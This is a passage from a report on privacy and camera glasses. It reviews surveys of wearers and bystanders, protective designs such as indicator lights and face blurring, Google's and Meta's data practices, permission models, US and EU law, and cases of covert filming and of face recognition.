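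The gaps were much wider in the gym: 1.04 points for sharing, 0.98 for what the recording contains, 0.81 for prior consent, 0.71 for notification and 0.58 for the recording's purpose. The researchers use these gaps to argue that bystanders want control more than information, but the second-largest gap, for what the recording contains, is about information.

Part of the difference may come from who took part. The wearers were enthusiasts, and 60% were men, compared with 49% of the bystanders. In Bozkir and Kasneci's German survey, men were less concerned about privacy than women. Wearers who knew more about the glasses were also less concerned, while bystanders' concern was high at every level of familiarity. People may worry less once they use the glasses, or people who worry less may be more likely to use them.

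### What wearers tell people nearby

*In Focus, Out of Privacy* (Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer view than scenario studies because it uses diaries. For 14 days, 15 people kept a diary about wearing Ray-Ban Stories, the predecessor of the Ray-Ban Meta, and then gave interviews. Six already used such glasses and nine were new to them.

The participants thought the recording light didn't work as a warning, because people can't see it in some conditions and don't know what it means. They felt that protecting bystanders was left to them, which they found an emotional burden. The light is also hard to improve because they wanted it to be both conspicuous, so that bystanders would know about the recording, and discreet, so that nobody would stare.

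Bhardwaj and colleagues found that new users thought more critically about the glasses than existing users did. This matches the pattern among the Chinese wearers, though 15 people are too few to show that habit is the cause.

In the *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics*, 103 American owners said how often they tell people nearby that they are recording in public:

| Answer | Share of owners |
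|---|---|
| Always | 4% |
| Often | 7% |
| Sometimes | 31% |
| Rarely | 23% |
| Never | 23% |
| Don't record in public | 12% |

The Security.org survey is weak evidence. Security.org is a commercial review site, it had to seek out extra owners to reach 103, and it says they don't represent all American owners. The 4% is about four people, so sampling error alone allows a range of roughly 2% to 10%. The question also covers both filming a stranger's face and filming a sunset on a crowded beach, which few phone users would announce either. Still, about half of the owners who record in public rarely or never tell anyone, and that proportion is too large to be due to sampling error.

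It also contrasts with what the Chinese wearers said. When asked how glasses should notify people besides using the light, 60% of them favoured telling people in person, compared with 35% of bystanders. Most of these wearers had never owned the glasses, and the Americans who did own them seldom told people. Bystanders preferred sounds (72%), and 41% of them favoured automatic alerts to their phones, compared with 25% of wearers. Neither method relies on the wearer to tell people.

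### Twelve protective technologies and four trade-offs

In their second study, Wang and colleagues examined whether technology could close the gap. They paired ten human-computer interaction researchers or designers with ten users of camera glasses. In sessions of about two hours, each pair rated twelve technologies from 1 to 7 and discussed which would suit public, semi-public and sensitive places. Wang and colleagues sorted the technologies into four groups and found a different trade-off in each.

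| Group | Technologies | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from the glasses | Ring of lights, sounds, outward-facing display, messages to nearby phones | A signal that people notice also disrupts what they are doing |
| Refusal by bystanders | Hand gestures, worn markers, preferences broadcast from a phone, permission requests sent to a phone | Bystanders gain control but have to defend themselves |
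| Automatic protection | Face blurring, switching the camera off in certain places | Stronger protection takes decisions away from the wearer |
| Tracing by platforms | Watermarks with the device's identity, face matching that alerts people to uploads | Holding people accountable requires more personal data |

Automatically switching the camera off in places such as changing rooms scored highest of the twelve options for privacy, with 6.8 among the researchers and 6.0 among the users. Participants admitted that this would be hard to build, since GPS can't distinguish one floor of a building from another. Users rated permission requests on a phone nearly as high for privacy (5.8) but gave them only 2.6 for convenience.

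For streets and parks, 80% of both groups chose the ring of lights, mainly because nobody could negotiate with a whole crowd. For gyms and changing rooms, 60% to 70% chose the automatic switch-off. Participants worried least about private gatherings, where they relied on friendship. The survey's bystanders worried more about such gatherings, and the party produced the largest difference in concern between the two groups.

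The people interviewed were researchers who knew the privacy literature and users who liked the glasses, and nobody took part as a bystander. Their ratings therefore show what informed people think of the ideas, not whether bystanders would feel protected. Most participants were in their twenties, and they judged descriptions and sketches instead of working devices.

Wang and colleagues propose, but haven't built, glasses that recognise the kind of place the wearer is in and change the protection accordingly. To record less in this way, the glasses would have to sense more, because they would need location data, estimates of crowd density and signs of what kind of institution the wearer has entered.

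### Indicator lights

Most people near camera glasses today will encounter only one of these protections, a light. Only 41% of the Chinese bystanders and 35% of the wearers considered it adequate. Bystanders doubted it for four reasons, each given by around four in ten of them: the light is too small, bright surroundings hide it, people unfamiliar with the glasses don't know what it means, and the wearer can cover it.

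Meta has enlarged the recording light and tried to stop wearers from covering it. According to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), the light on the Ray-Ban Meta blinks and is 2 mm across, up from 0.9 mm on the previous model. The paper also describes a sensor that stops the camera if the wearer covers the light while recording. But Bell (2026), in *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record*, reported in August that people had still been able to record with the light covered. Meta's fix was its second privacy update in less than two months. In July, Constantin (2026), in *Smart glasses privacy reckoning*, described another change to the light and reported that Meta was testing glasses that sense their surroundings all the time.

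A harder problem is that the light on Meta's newer glasses doesn't come on every time the camera is used. It comes on when the wearer takes a photo, records a video or streams, but not when the camera supplies an image to the AI assistant. Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that came on for every question, and that bystanders care most about images someone will keep and share. It says it takes steps such as removing identifying details from the assistant's images. On the first generation of Ray-Ban Metas, the light still comes on for every use of the camera.

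Meta's point about habit is reasonable, and the Chinese bystanders did care a lot about sharing. But O'Hagan and colleagues' respondents worried most about software that identifies or analyses people, a kind of use for which the light now stays off. A bystander who sees no light can therefore conclude that the wearer isn't saving a picture, but not that the camera is off. Typically, more than half of O'Hagan and colleagues' respondents wanted to know what the device was doing, not just that it was active.

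In the *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics*, 85% of American adults favoured a law requiring a visual indicator during recording. In Germany, 82% of people aged 16 and over consider clear marking important and 76% don't want others to record them with smart glasses, according to the *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom. In the same survey, 43% had used smart glasses or would like to. The last two figures add up to more than 100%, so some of the people who have used the glasses or would like to must also object to others recording them with such glasses.

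### Asking first

Asking permission would meet the bystanders' demand for consent, and it needs no new technology. One participant in Wang and colleagues' interviews thought a simple "don't record me" would be enough. But another pointed out that at a tourist site he might have to ask 100 people, and by then the moment he wanted to film would have passed. A respondent to O'Hagan and colleagues' survey noted that glasses that can zoom or amplify distant speech also affect people too far away to ask.

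Designers have looked for quicker ways to ask bystanders for consent. *Designing Effective Consent Mechanisms for Spontaneous Interactions in Augmented Reality* (Windl, Laboda and Mayer, 2025) examines consent in unplanned encounters from the viewpoints of both the user and the other person. *See Me If You Can* (2026) proposes a protocol that blurs bystanders by default and restores their image only if they agree, which the researchers discussed with 18 wearers and bystanders. Wearers then don't need to ask people who are irrelevant to them, but the protection depends on the blurring working.

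### Automatic blurring

Blurring requires no effort from bystanders, but software has to decide whom to blur. Corbett and colleagues distinguish a bystander from a "subject", someone who has given consent and with whom the wearer means to interact. Their example is glasses that help a person with memory loss by displaying relatives' names. The software must recognise the wearer's brother and ignore the other patients in the room. A user interviewed by Wang and colleagues described the same problem in a street video, where the person he wanted to film might be at the edge of the picture.

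A system called BystandAR uses the wearer's eye movements and the direction of voices to work out whom the wearer is talking to, and treats everyone else as a bystander. It protects strangers by collecting more sensitive data about the wearer. Blurring faces also uses battery power. One user said her glasses could record only four ten-minute videos on a charge, and that blurring faces would reduce that number.

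Even accurate face blurring leaves clues to a person's identity, such as their voice, gait or name badge, and O'Hagan and colleagues warn that machine learning can reconstruct some obscured data. Bystanders also can't see that the blurring is happening, and a researcher in the interviews thought they would still feel uncomfortable for that reason. The face redaction on Google's glasses has the same weakness, because someone who sees the camera pointing at them can't check whether their face is being redacted.

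### Opt-out signals

A bystander could refuse data collection by raising a palm, wearing a printed code or setting a preference on their phone that nearby glasses detect. More than 70% of O'Hagan and colleagues' respondents typically liked the idea of setting their preferences in advance. In Wang and colleagues' interviews, none of the users chose gestures for public places. One said gestures shift the burden to the victim, and a researcher compared worn markers to victim-blaming.

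Refusing in advance also requires people to expect the glasses, own a suitable phone and keep it charged. The glasses must be built to act on the signal too, and without a common standard a manufacturer can ignore it. Some designs need the data that the person wants to withhold. Cardea, for example, identifies people biometrically to look up their privacy preferences, so it has to recognise even people who don't want to be recognised. In an earlier study that O'Hagan and colleagues describe, a participant said that the server behind such an app bothered them as much as the headset did.

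Bystanders can also protect themselves without relying on the wearer's device. FacePET, for example, is a pair of glasses with infrared lights that blind cameras. It works against any device, but few people would wear it every day in case they meet someone with a camera.

### Recording only when speech triggers it

If the glasses recorded only after a spoken command, people nearby would hear the request. Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign* lists bright lights, sounds and voice activation cues among the signals that European regulators recommend. Wang and colleagues did not include speech triggers among their twelve technologies, so their study has no ratings for this approach.

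Relying on a spoken command to alert people nearby has several weaknesses. The microphones must listen for the command, so they are already on before anyone speaks. A wearer can say the command quietly or in a noisy street, or can start a recording on current glasses with a touch instead. A stranger who does hear the command may not know whether the wearer has asked for a photo or a weather report. The recording also includes whatever other people are saying.

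Glasses could instead start recording whenever they detect any speech. That would save power and storage, but it would be worse for bystanders because the glasses would mainly record conversations, the kind of audio that upset people most in the 2014 American survey.

### What the law requires

The United States has no general federal data protection law like the European Union's. People can usually film others in public without consent, although the owner of a shop or gym can forbid it. Audio recording is more restricted. The *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* cites a legal analysis that counts 11 states where everyone in a conversation must consent to its recording. Elsewhere, one participant's consent is generally enough, and the wearer can be that participant. This doesn't cover a conversation that the wearer's microphones pick up from the next table, since nobody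 in it has agreed.

Several states have considered rules specifically for smart glasses. Pennsylvania's House Bill 2603 would require a visible recording light that the owner can't disable and allow fines on retailers (Littlechild, 2026, *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light On All Smart Glasses*). California's legislature passed a bill to penalise people who use smart glasses to record others without permission in places generally considered private, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (LAist, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*). He acknowledged the risks but considered the safeguards too broad (Sataua, 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*). Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*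 that lawmakers should use existing laws against misuse and pass a comprehensive federal privacy law instead of singling out one technology.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever glasses process information about an identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) specifies that processing includes capturing and collecting data as well as storing it. The GDPR can therefore apply to an image that the assistant analyses and then discards, even though the light on Meta's glasses stays off. Whoever is responsible for the processing needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own.

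The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, which would cover a video of a family dinner. According to Krempl's *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* (2026), Hamburg's data protection commissioner holds that wearers lose this exemption if they film uninvolved people or allow Meta to train AI on their recordings. The commissioner sees hardly any legal basis for everyday use of Meta's glasses in public unless the company improves their design and default settings.

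According to Rijo's (2026) summary in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, the EDPB also holds manufacturers responsible for ensuring that bystanders know about a recording, instead of leaving this to customers. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain want a common EU position on the glasses, while European Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has expressed confidence in the existing rules.

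Those rules may soon become looser for AI companies. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that member states support changes to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for training AI and remove the unconditional right to object. Bystanders who don't know they were recorded can't use the right to object, whether or not it is unconditional.

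## Consent and control for the wearer

Wearers must accept terms before their glasses or headset will work, but their agreement is rarely well informed. Permission screens list sensors, but people object mainly to how their data is used and what is inferred from it. A study of virtual-reality apps found that about 70% of their data flows were not properly disclosed. Companies also do a lot with wearers' data without asking for consent.

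Wearers can give informed consent only if they know what a company will do with their data, can refuse one use without giving up the device, and can change their minds later. Google's and Meta's glasses meet these conditions to different degrees, and Meta's rules depend on where the wearer lives.

### What Google and Meta keep, and what wearers can switch off

In November 2026, Google promised to keep images out of the user's history, AI training and advertising, but the promise covers only what the camera captures. Spoken requests seem to fall under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers Gemini on Android XR, the glasses' platform.

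While a setting called "Keep activity" is on, Google saves the user's Gemini chats, including the audio, and deletes them after 18 months unless the user picks another period. It trains AI models on the transcripts but, by default, not on the audio. Human reviewers read a sample of chats, and Google keeps those for up to three years, disconnected from the account, even if the user deletes everything else. With the setting off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback, but Gemini loses access to some connected apps, including Google Workspace.

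The promise about images probably protects wearers less than it seems to. If a wearer asks Gemini to read out a prescription, the photograph isn't saved in the history, but the answer is part of the chat. Unless Google treats chats from the glasses differently, it could save the name of the medicine and use it for training.

Meta keeps more data, especially in the United States. In April 2025 it emailed owners of its glasses to say they could no longer stop it from storing their voice recordings (MacRumors, 2025). The assistant could also use the camera unless owners turned off the "Hey Meta" wake phrase. Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company keeps recordings and transcripts for up to a year. If the glasses record because they misheard the wake phrase, Meta deletes the recording within 90 days of detecting the mistake. Trained reviewers listen to some recordings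 at an altered pitch, which disguises the voice but not the words. Owners can delete recordings only after Meta has stored them.

When a wearer asks Meta's assistant about something in view, Ray-Ban Meta glasses take a photo that never appears in the gallery. Meta stores it, and contractors may review and label it to train AI, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?*. Ordinary photos stay on the wearer's devices unless the wearer shares them or turns on cloud storage, which keeps copies for 30 days. Meta told Engadget that it doesn't train AI on these ordinary photos, whether or not cloud storage is on. MacRumors had reported in 2025 that Meta could use photos sent for cloud processing to improve its products, so either the rule has changed or one of the accounts is wrong.

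Meta's British policy, which took effect on 12 October (Meta, 2026), lets wearers choose whether to store voice recordings, and the assistant works either way. Meta still uses the transcripts and submitted images to improve its AI.

The companies also differ on advertising. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users if that changes. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its assistant, including those spoken through the glasses, to choose ads and posts (Fortune, 2025). People can't opt out, but the change excluded the United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea, according to Storyboard18's *Meta to use AI chats to power ads, starting December 16* (2025).

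| | Google's glasses | Meta's glasses, United States | Meta's glasses, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images for the assistant | Kept out of history, training and ads | Stored; may train AI | May train AI |
| Voice recordings | Saved while "Keep activity" is on; train AI only if the wearer agrees | Stored for up to a year; train AI | Stored for product improvement only if the wearer agrees |
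| Transcripts | Train AI while "Keep activity" is on | Stored for up to a year; train AI | Train AI |
| Use of chats for ads | No | Yes, with no opt-out | Not part of the December 2025 change |
| Main control | Turn off "Keep activity" | Delete recordings afterwards, or turn off "Hey Meta" | Refuse voice storage, or turn off the assistant |
| Inferences mentioned | "Personalised insights" from chats | General location from images; interests from chats | General location from images |

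Google and Meta tell wearers little about what they infer from their data. Google lets eligible users see, correct and delete a summary of what Gemini has remembered about them, which is a rare chance to check a company's conclusions. Meta (2025) states in its US policy that its assistant may work out a wearer's general location from images. UploadVR quotes Meta's example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees ads for hiking boots.

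Meta says it excludes conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership from ad targeting. The list closely resembles the special categories in European data protection law. But the exclusion doesn't prevent every inference about these topics. For example, repeated requests for gluten-free restaurants could suggest an illness that the wearer never mentions.

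Much of this processing doesn't rest on consent. In Britain, Meta uses transcripts and submitted images to improve its products on the legal basis of legitimate interests, which doesn't require permission. Google relies on the same basis to develop its AI, but on consent for a few things, such as training on audio. Wearers who dislike this first have to find out about it, and at least five documents apply to an owner of Meta's glasses and wristband: the general privacy policy, a supplement for devices, the AI terms, and separate notices for voice and the wristband.

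Under Meta's *Wrist Input Privacy Notice* (2026), an owner who reports a fault may have to repeat gestures or write words by hand. Meta keeps the muscle signals, linked to the owner's account, until the owner deletes them. It may use them to develop new features as well as to investigate the fault.

### Why permission by sensor fits the evidence badly

Android XR has six separate permissions for coarse and fine eye tracking, face tracking, hand tracking, and coarse and fine scene understanding, according to Google's *Understand permissions for XR*. An app must request each one while it is running. Google's *XR_ANDROID_eye_tracking* (2025) describes coarse eye tracking as suitable for a simple avatar and fine tracking as a more accurate estimate of where the eyes point. On Google's glasses, apps must also ask before using the camera, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy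 problem*.

The great advantage of this system is that the operating system can withhold data from any app that lacks permission. But the wearer can't learn from a sensor's name who will receive the data or what for, and those details had the clearest effects on comfort in the surveys. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Extended Reality Technology & Data Flows* separates sensors from the functions they support and the uses those functions allow. Android's prompts cover the sensors and functions but not the uses.

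A single permission therefore covers both uses the wearer welcomes and uses they would refuse. Refusing it may not prevent an unwanted inference either, because software can often infer the same thing from other data. In Jarin and colleagues' tests, body motion was a more reliable indicator of people's gender than eye data. Someone who refuses eye tracking to hide their gender from a game gains little if the game still receives their head and hand movements.

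### Worked example: gaze data for menus and for ads

Suppose a shopping app on a headset lets people pick menu items by looking at them, and the developer later decides to sell advertising based on what users look at.

| Step | Permission by sensor | Permission by purpose |
|---|---|---|
| First use | The app asks for eye tracking, and the wearer agrees in order to use the menu | The app asks to use gaze for selecting items, and the wearer agrees |
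| Normal use | The app receives a continuous gaze stream and matches it to products on the screen | The app may use gaze only to select items |
| An update adds advertising | No new prompt, because the app already has eye tracking | A second prompt asks about advertising |
| The wearer objects | They must turn off eye tracking and lose the menu | They refuse advertising and keep the menu |

Steil and colleagues' 2019 survey asked about almost exactly these two uses. Of the respondents, 71% accepted the first and 19% accepted the second, so at least 52% accepted the first but not the second. Wearers cannot express that choice when they grant permission by sensor.

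The tracker also collects far more data than the app needs. If it takes 60 readings a second, a 20-minute session produces 72,000. If the wearer chooses 40 items in that time, the app needs to learn about only 40 events. The other readings show what the wearer looked at but didn't buy, which is the part an advertiser would want.

Stating a purpose on a permission prompt doesn't limit how an app uses the data unless something enforces it. Apple's Vision Pro comes close to enforcing it when wearers select items by looking at them. The headset highlights whatever the wearer is looking at without telling the app, and the app receives only the item the wearer chose with a pinch. The app therefore has no gaze record to sell, though it can still sell the list of choices. The 2024 GAZEploit study showed that gaze information could still leak. Researchers worked out what people were typing on the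 Vision Pro's gaze-controlled keyboard by watching their avatars' eyes in video calls. Apple then changed the software to suspend the avatar during typing.

Meta's Quest Pro processes images of the wearer's eyes on the headset, but if the wearer enables eye tracking, apps can receive "abstracted gaze data", and each app's own privacy policy then applies. Meta handles facial expression data the same way. It allows developers to use this data only for listed purposes but warns that it does not control what they do with it. Magic Leap, which makes AR headsets, keeps eye data on the device and collects none itself, but an employer that manages the headset may collect it, and someone who wears the headset for work may not be able to refuse.

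Asking permission for each purpose would also mean more questions. With Android XR's six permissions and four purposes (running a feature, improving the product, advertising and sharing with other companies), an app could ask up to 24 questions, and ten such apps could ask up to 240. Companies could shorten the list by merging purposes under a phrase like "improving our services", but then wearers would again be unable to accept one purpose and refuse another.

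### Better notices, and data flows that no notice mentions

Researchers have looked for forms of consent that suit a virtual world better than a page of text. Paneva and colleagues asked 12 students of game design and media to invent ways of showing and controlling data collection, using rooms from the escape game built to harvest players' data. The students sketched in 3D inside the rooms, and privacy experts then discussed a selection of their designs.

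In one design, players carry a privacy book and put "accept" or "deny" stickers on each kind of data. In another, they find a notice on a computer in the room, print and sign it, and put it in a green tube to accept or a red one to refuse. Paneva and colleagues draw on the sessions and the expert discussion to recommend consent tied to an explicit purpose, detailed options that people can change later, and game elements that don't make the decision seem trivial. The designers struggled to inform players without spoiling the game, and to balance players' interests against the company's.

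These ideas came from people in their early twenties who already knew how games work, and the sketches can't show whether players would make better decisions. A player who wants to get on with an escape room may push the form into the green tube as quickly as they would click "agree". Evidence from phones is somewhat encouraging, though. Paneva and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw pictures of the data that apps collected became more concerned and often stopped using the apps sooner.

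An interface cannot inform wearers about data flows that the developer does not disclose. In *OVRseen*, Trimananda and colleagues (2022) decrypted the network traffic of popular apps on Meta's Quest 2 headset and compared each data flow, defined as a combination of app, data type and destination, with the app's privacy policy. About 70% of the flows were not properly disclosed, and 69% served purposes unrelated to the app's core functions.

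A data flow can be improperly disclosed without being secret, for example because the policy is too vague or leaves out a company whose software the developer built into the app. The tests date from before the Quest Pro added eye and face tracking, so the 70% mainly describes identifiers, device details and usage data, not gaze. The figure may well have changed since. Still, users who had read every policy would have missed most of what the apps sent.

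Wearers also can't protect themselves against data collection they don't know about. In their 2024 survey *Privacy in Immersive Extended Reality*, Hadan and co-authors linked limited awareness of the sensors to a narrower range of protective strategies. One example they give is the collection of involuntary body signals that indicate emotion. Muting a microphone, for instance, doesn't stop a device from recording how the wearer's pupils widen. Hadan and co-authors recommend privacy choices designed for XR and more open data practices. The choices would help little if wearers still didn't know what data their devices collect.

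### The law on data about the wearer

In the European Union, the GDPR requires consent to be specific and limits the reuse of data for purposes incompatible with the original one. Consent given to the shopping app for menus would therefore not cover advertising. Companies also need a particular justification, such as explicit consent, to process special categories of data, which include health data, data on sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify a person.

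Under EU law, gaze data falls into the special category of biometric data when a company processes it to identify the wearer, but not when the same readings only move a cursor. Inferences can also bring ordinary data under the stricter rules for special categories. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2022 that a spouse's name could be protected because it indirectly revealed sexual orientation. If a shopping app concluded from a wearer's gaze that she was pregnant, it would very likely be handling health data.

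The EU's AI Act bans some inferences even when people consent to them. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans systems that use biometric data to sort people by characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation.

In the United States, wearers' rights depend on the state:

- **Illinois** has required companies since 2008 to obtain a written release before collecting a voiceprint, an iris or retina scan, or a scan of the hand or face. People can sue, with damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. A gaze direction is probably not an iris scan, and an ordinary voice recording is not a voiceprint until software computes one.
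- **Washington**'s My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. Companies need consent to collect such data beyond what a requested service needs, and separate consent to share it.
- **Colorado** and **California** added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Colorado protects it only if a company uses it, or intends to, for identification. California's definition covers the central and peripheral nervous systems but excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information".
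- **Connecticut** has a narrower definition, which covers only the central nervous system.

California might count the readings from Meta's wristband as neural data, because nerves trigger the muscle activity it measures, but Connecticut's definition seems to exclude them. California's neural category would not cover a headset's estimate of mental effort based on the wearer's pupils, even if that estimate were just as revealing. Washington and the EU come closest to protecting what people in the surveys worried about, because their rules can cover conclusions drawn from the data as well as the data itself.

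American health privacy rules protect wearers less than many may expect. In *Addressing the Privacy Implications of Mixed Reality*, Shadowen and Hosfelt (2020) point out that HIPAA, the main federal law, applies to particular organisations, such as hospitals and insurers, rather than to types of data. A heart rate reading that is protected in a clinic's file is usually unprotected in a game company's.

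### Acceptance or resignation

People who say in a survey that they accept data collection may have stopped believing that they can prevent it. Draper and Turow (2019) call this digital resignation, in which people want control over what companies know about them but feel unable to get it. Turow and colleagues had earlier surveyed about 1,500 Americans by telephone and found that 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little. Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 61% of Americans doubted that anything they did about their privacy would make much difference, and that 56% frequently clicked "agree" without reading.

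Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage people to feel resigned to losing control of their data, for example through jargon and vague reassurances. People may expect to be tracked without having agreed to it, and that expectation can make a new practice easier to introduce. When Meta announced that it would use AI conversations for ads, its privacy and data-policy manager, Christy Harris, told reporters that the company wanted to give notice "even if people already thought that we were doing this", according to Fortune.

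Several of the survey results are consistent with people being resigned to data collection. Ten of Gallardo and colleagues' interviewees were comfortable sharing their location because they were used to it, which could mean that they were content to share it or that they had given up objecting. Bozkir and Kasneci suggested resignation as one reason cloud processing worried people no more than processing on the device.

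Resignation can't explain the surveys as a whole. Participants distinguished sharply between recipients and between purposes, which someone who had given up entirely would have little reason to do. They minded a company's employees seeing their data much more than they minded its cloud having it. More likely, resignation applies mostly to collection that people have lived with for years, such as location tracking by phones. They may still resist the collection of something new, like voiceprints or facial expressions.

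Surveys could distinguish people who accept a use of their data from people who are resigned to it. After asking whether respondents are comfortable with the use, researchers could ask whether they would switch it off if that took one tap and removed no features. People who accept the use would mostly leave it on. The answers would matter for consent, because people who go along with a use only out of resignation have hardly consented to it.

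### Individual choice and binding defaults

People differ widely over sharing the same data, which is the best reason to let them choose. Otoo and colleagues' participants, for example, split almost evenly over sharing raw gaze data after seeing their own, so a uniform rule would be wrong for one group or the other. Some wearers also have more to gain from sharing. Blind people can use Meta's assistant to describe what is in front of them, and a strict limit on training with wearers' images might make those descriptions worse.

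Software could reduce the work of choosing privacy settings. Paneva and colleagues describe a privacy assistant for phones that learned people's preferences and suggested settings. Users adopted almost 80% of its suggestions. But the assistant could only adjust settings that already existed, so it couldn't have offered American owners of Meta's glasses a way to refuse voice storage.

A binding default is a protective setting that a company must apply from the start and can't undo through its own terms. In the strictest version, the wearer can't waive it either. Supporters can point to Meta's April 2025 change, which removed a choice that owners had when they bought the glasses. They can also argue that people give up their data for too little. Shadowen and Hosfelt cite an experiment in which most participants would sell personal information for little more than 25 cents, although small sums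 in an experiment may not reflect what people would do with a record of their gaze. Mistakes with body data are also hard to reverse, because people can't change their eyes after a breach the way they can change a password.

Makers already impose some strict limits. Parents of children aged 10 to 12 can't turn on eye tracking or facial expression tracking for the child's account on Meta's headsets, even if they are well informed. Pogorelec reports that Google Play bans apps that use the glasses' camera for real-time facial identification. But the companies that set these limits can also change them.

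Letting wearers choose makes most sense for features, while binding defaults make most sense for secondary uses such as advertising. If the 19% in the 2019 survey is roughly right, turning gaze-based advertising off by default would suit about four in five people without asking them anything, and the rest could turn it on. Turning it on by default would leave the majority to find a setting that many of them don't know exists. The sample was small and unusual, so the percentage is uncertain, but only a large error would reverse the conclusion. For uses such as an employer inferring emotions, consent means little because a worker may not dare to refuse, so Europe's ban makes more sense there than a prompt.

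Binding defaults also require compliance checks. Researchers can intercept an app's traffic and show that it sends gaze data to an advertising company, but they can't see what a developer does with the data on its own servers. A regulator would have to inspect the company, or the operating system would have to withhold gaze data from the app.

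## Documented surveillance and misuse

Outsiders can rarely see what a company does on its servers. Most of what the public knows about the misuse of smart glasses therefore comes from workers who watched the footage, people who found videos of themselves online, and the lawsuits and official inquiries that followed. Nearly all of these cases involve Meta, but it sold an estimated 82% of smart glasses in 2025, so the cases can't show whether its glasses are worse for privacy than other companies' glasses.

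The best-documented harms come from ordinary video. Wearers have filmed strangers and posted the videos, and contractors have watched footage of wearers in bathrooms and bedrooms. The evidence on face recognition is mostly about what the glasses could be used to do, and there is even less evidence on gaze and body data.

### Covert filming and posting

In October 2025 the technology news site 404 Media reported that men had worn Ray-Ban Metas into massage parlours across the United States and asked the workers for sex. Instagram accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers posted the videos. The site's *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026) also describes August 2026 research on "pickup artists", men who film themselves approaching women and publish the footage as entertainment or advice. The researchers argue that Meta's platforms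 encourage such videos. This is awkward for Meta, which both sells the glasses and owns Instagram.

In January 2026, a woman told the BBC that someone had filmed her with smart glasses and that the video went online with her phone number. She said callers "bombarded" her and men who had seen the video stalked her at work, none of which required AI. In CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses*, another woman complained that she "had no say" in the filming.

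According to YAC News' *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026), police and prosecutors in France, Spain, South Korea, Japan and the United States have opened cases against men accused of secretly filming with Meta's glasses. YAC News is a small outlet and an open case is not a conviction, so the list is better evidence of how widely the problem has spread than of how common it is.

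Meta has responded in stages:

- In July 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said it would ban users who post videos of themselves harassing or pranking people with smart glasses.
- In August Meta closed the loophole that had let people record with the warning light covered.
- In September it unveiled a line of audio-only glasses, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*.
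- Also in September, it switched off the cameras of thousands of users who had tampered with the light. The Swedish journalist Colliander (2026), in *Meta släcker kameran på tusentals "pervo-glasögon"*, remarked that this left them with a pair of very expensive Bluetooth headphones.

If the "thousands" of pairs that Meta disabled number fewer than 10,000, they amount to at most one for every 700 that it sold in 2025. That figure includes only people whom Meta caught, and leaves out anyone who filmed strangers with the light working normally. The light is so easy to miss that a man who wants to film women secretly may see no need to tamper with it.

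The Instagram ban is similarly limited. It applies after the harm has occurred, to people who post on Instagram and are recognisably harassing someone, and anyone can easily repost a video on another site.

### Linking a face to a name

The best-known use of face recognition with smart glasses is still a demonstration. In 2024, Harvard students combined a pair of Ray-Ban Metas with a commercial face-search service and identified strangers on the Boston subway in real time (coalition letter from the ACLU of Massachusetts, 2026). The students presented it as a warning and did not release their software. The strangers briefly lost their anonymity. The demonstration shows that products already on sale can be used to identify people this way, but it is not evidence that criminals are doing so.

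The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta intended to add face recognition to its glasses. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, raised the plan with the US Federal Trade Commission the same month, in a letter that also cites reporting on "shadow profiles", the information that Facebook holds about people who never signed up (EPIC, 2026). In April, the ACLU coalition wrote to Meta about the feature, called "Name Tag", and about "super sensing" glasses with cameras that stay on. The coalition considers both a far bigger threat than the students' project because they would reach many more people.

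To identify a stranger, an outsider has to search a huge collection of photographs and accept some false matches. Meta could narrow the search by starting with the wearer's friends, their friends, or people who live nearby, whose names and photographs it already has.

In March, Senators Edward Markey, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley wrote to Meta about the plan. They warned that the glasses could reveal a stranger's name or social media profile, possibly even when that person had made the profile private (Markey, 2026). They argued in the letter that this would make stalking and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) much easier. According to Merkley's *Wyden, Merkley Demand Transparency from Meta on Facial Recognition Technology*, they also asked whether wearers and the people around them could have their biometric data deleted, and whether Meta uses such data to train its models. They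 asked for answers by 6 April.

In June, Croona (2026) reported in the Swedish newspaper Dagens ETC that face recognition had already "crept into" Meta's AI glasses. The article, *Ansiktsigenkänning har smugits in i Metas AI-glasögon*, quoted a Swedish authority that called it surveillance on a new level. No documented case involving face recognition yet has the identifiable victims and known chain of events of the massage-parlour videos. The case of the BBC's interviewee also shows that a stalker doesn't need face recognition if a phone number comes with the video.

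### Contractors who watched wearers' footage

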